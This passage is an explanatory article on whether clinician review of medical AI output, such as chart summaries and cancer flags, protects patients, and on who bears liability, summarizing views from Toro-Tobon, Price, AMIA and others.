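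Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that relying on clinicians to review AI output shifts responsibility for its safety from developers to doctors, and that patients cannot depend on that review as a failsafe. They describe a specialist who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the AI's answer, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision and may be liable if the AI is right. The doctor carries the risk either way, although she did not build the tool and cannot see how it reached its answer.

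Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in a 2026 viewpoint, summarized in HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to cursory approval. Duke Health's *Comment* describes a less sweeping position, that review protects patients only if clinicians know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it and can intervene in practice. A doctor reading a chart summary usually has the authority and can intervene, but often lacks the time and seldom knows where the tool tends to go wrong.

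W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025) that physicians are poorly prepared for the oversight that current rules leave to them. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited roles for now. In the longer term, he would have regulators evaluate some systems for use without constant oversight by clinicians, and have experts audit random samples once the systems are in use. He told Michigan Law that a tool meant to do an ophthalmologist's work loses its value if an ophthalmologist has to check every answer. An AI summary tool likewise loses its value if a clinician has to check every summary.

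Price's proposal would require a hospital to show that unreviewed drafts are accurate enough, rather than assume that doctors will catch the tool's errors. The drafts would need much less improvement to meet that standard where doctors miss most errors, as they did with the drafted replies to patients, than where review works well. The hospital would also have to count omissions and weigh errors by the harm they could do, because a tool with a low overall error rate could still make a few dangerous mistakes.

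The two sides are closer than their dispute suggests. AMIA itself writes that a human in the loop is not a sufficient safeguard unless people with the right expertise have power at the right points, and Price expects clinicians to remain involved in many settings for a long time. They differ mainly on whether a hospital may count the clinician's review as proof that a tool is safe.

Price's idea of a limited role suggests a way to divide the review of chart summaries. Software and auditors could compare summaries with the record, which they can do without knowing the patient. The doctor could compare the summary with what she knows or learns from the patient, and open the chart for any fact that would change her next decision. But a hospital that limits her role this way would also have to limit her liability. Guidance such as the Australasian Institute of Digital Health's still makes her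 answerable for every line.
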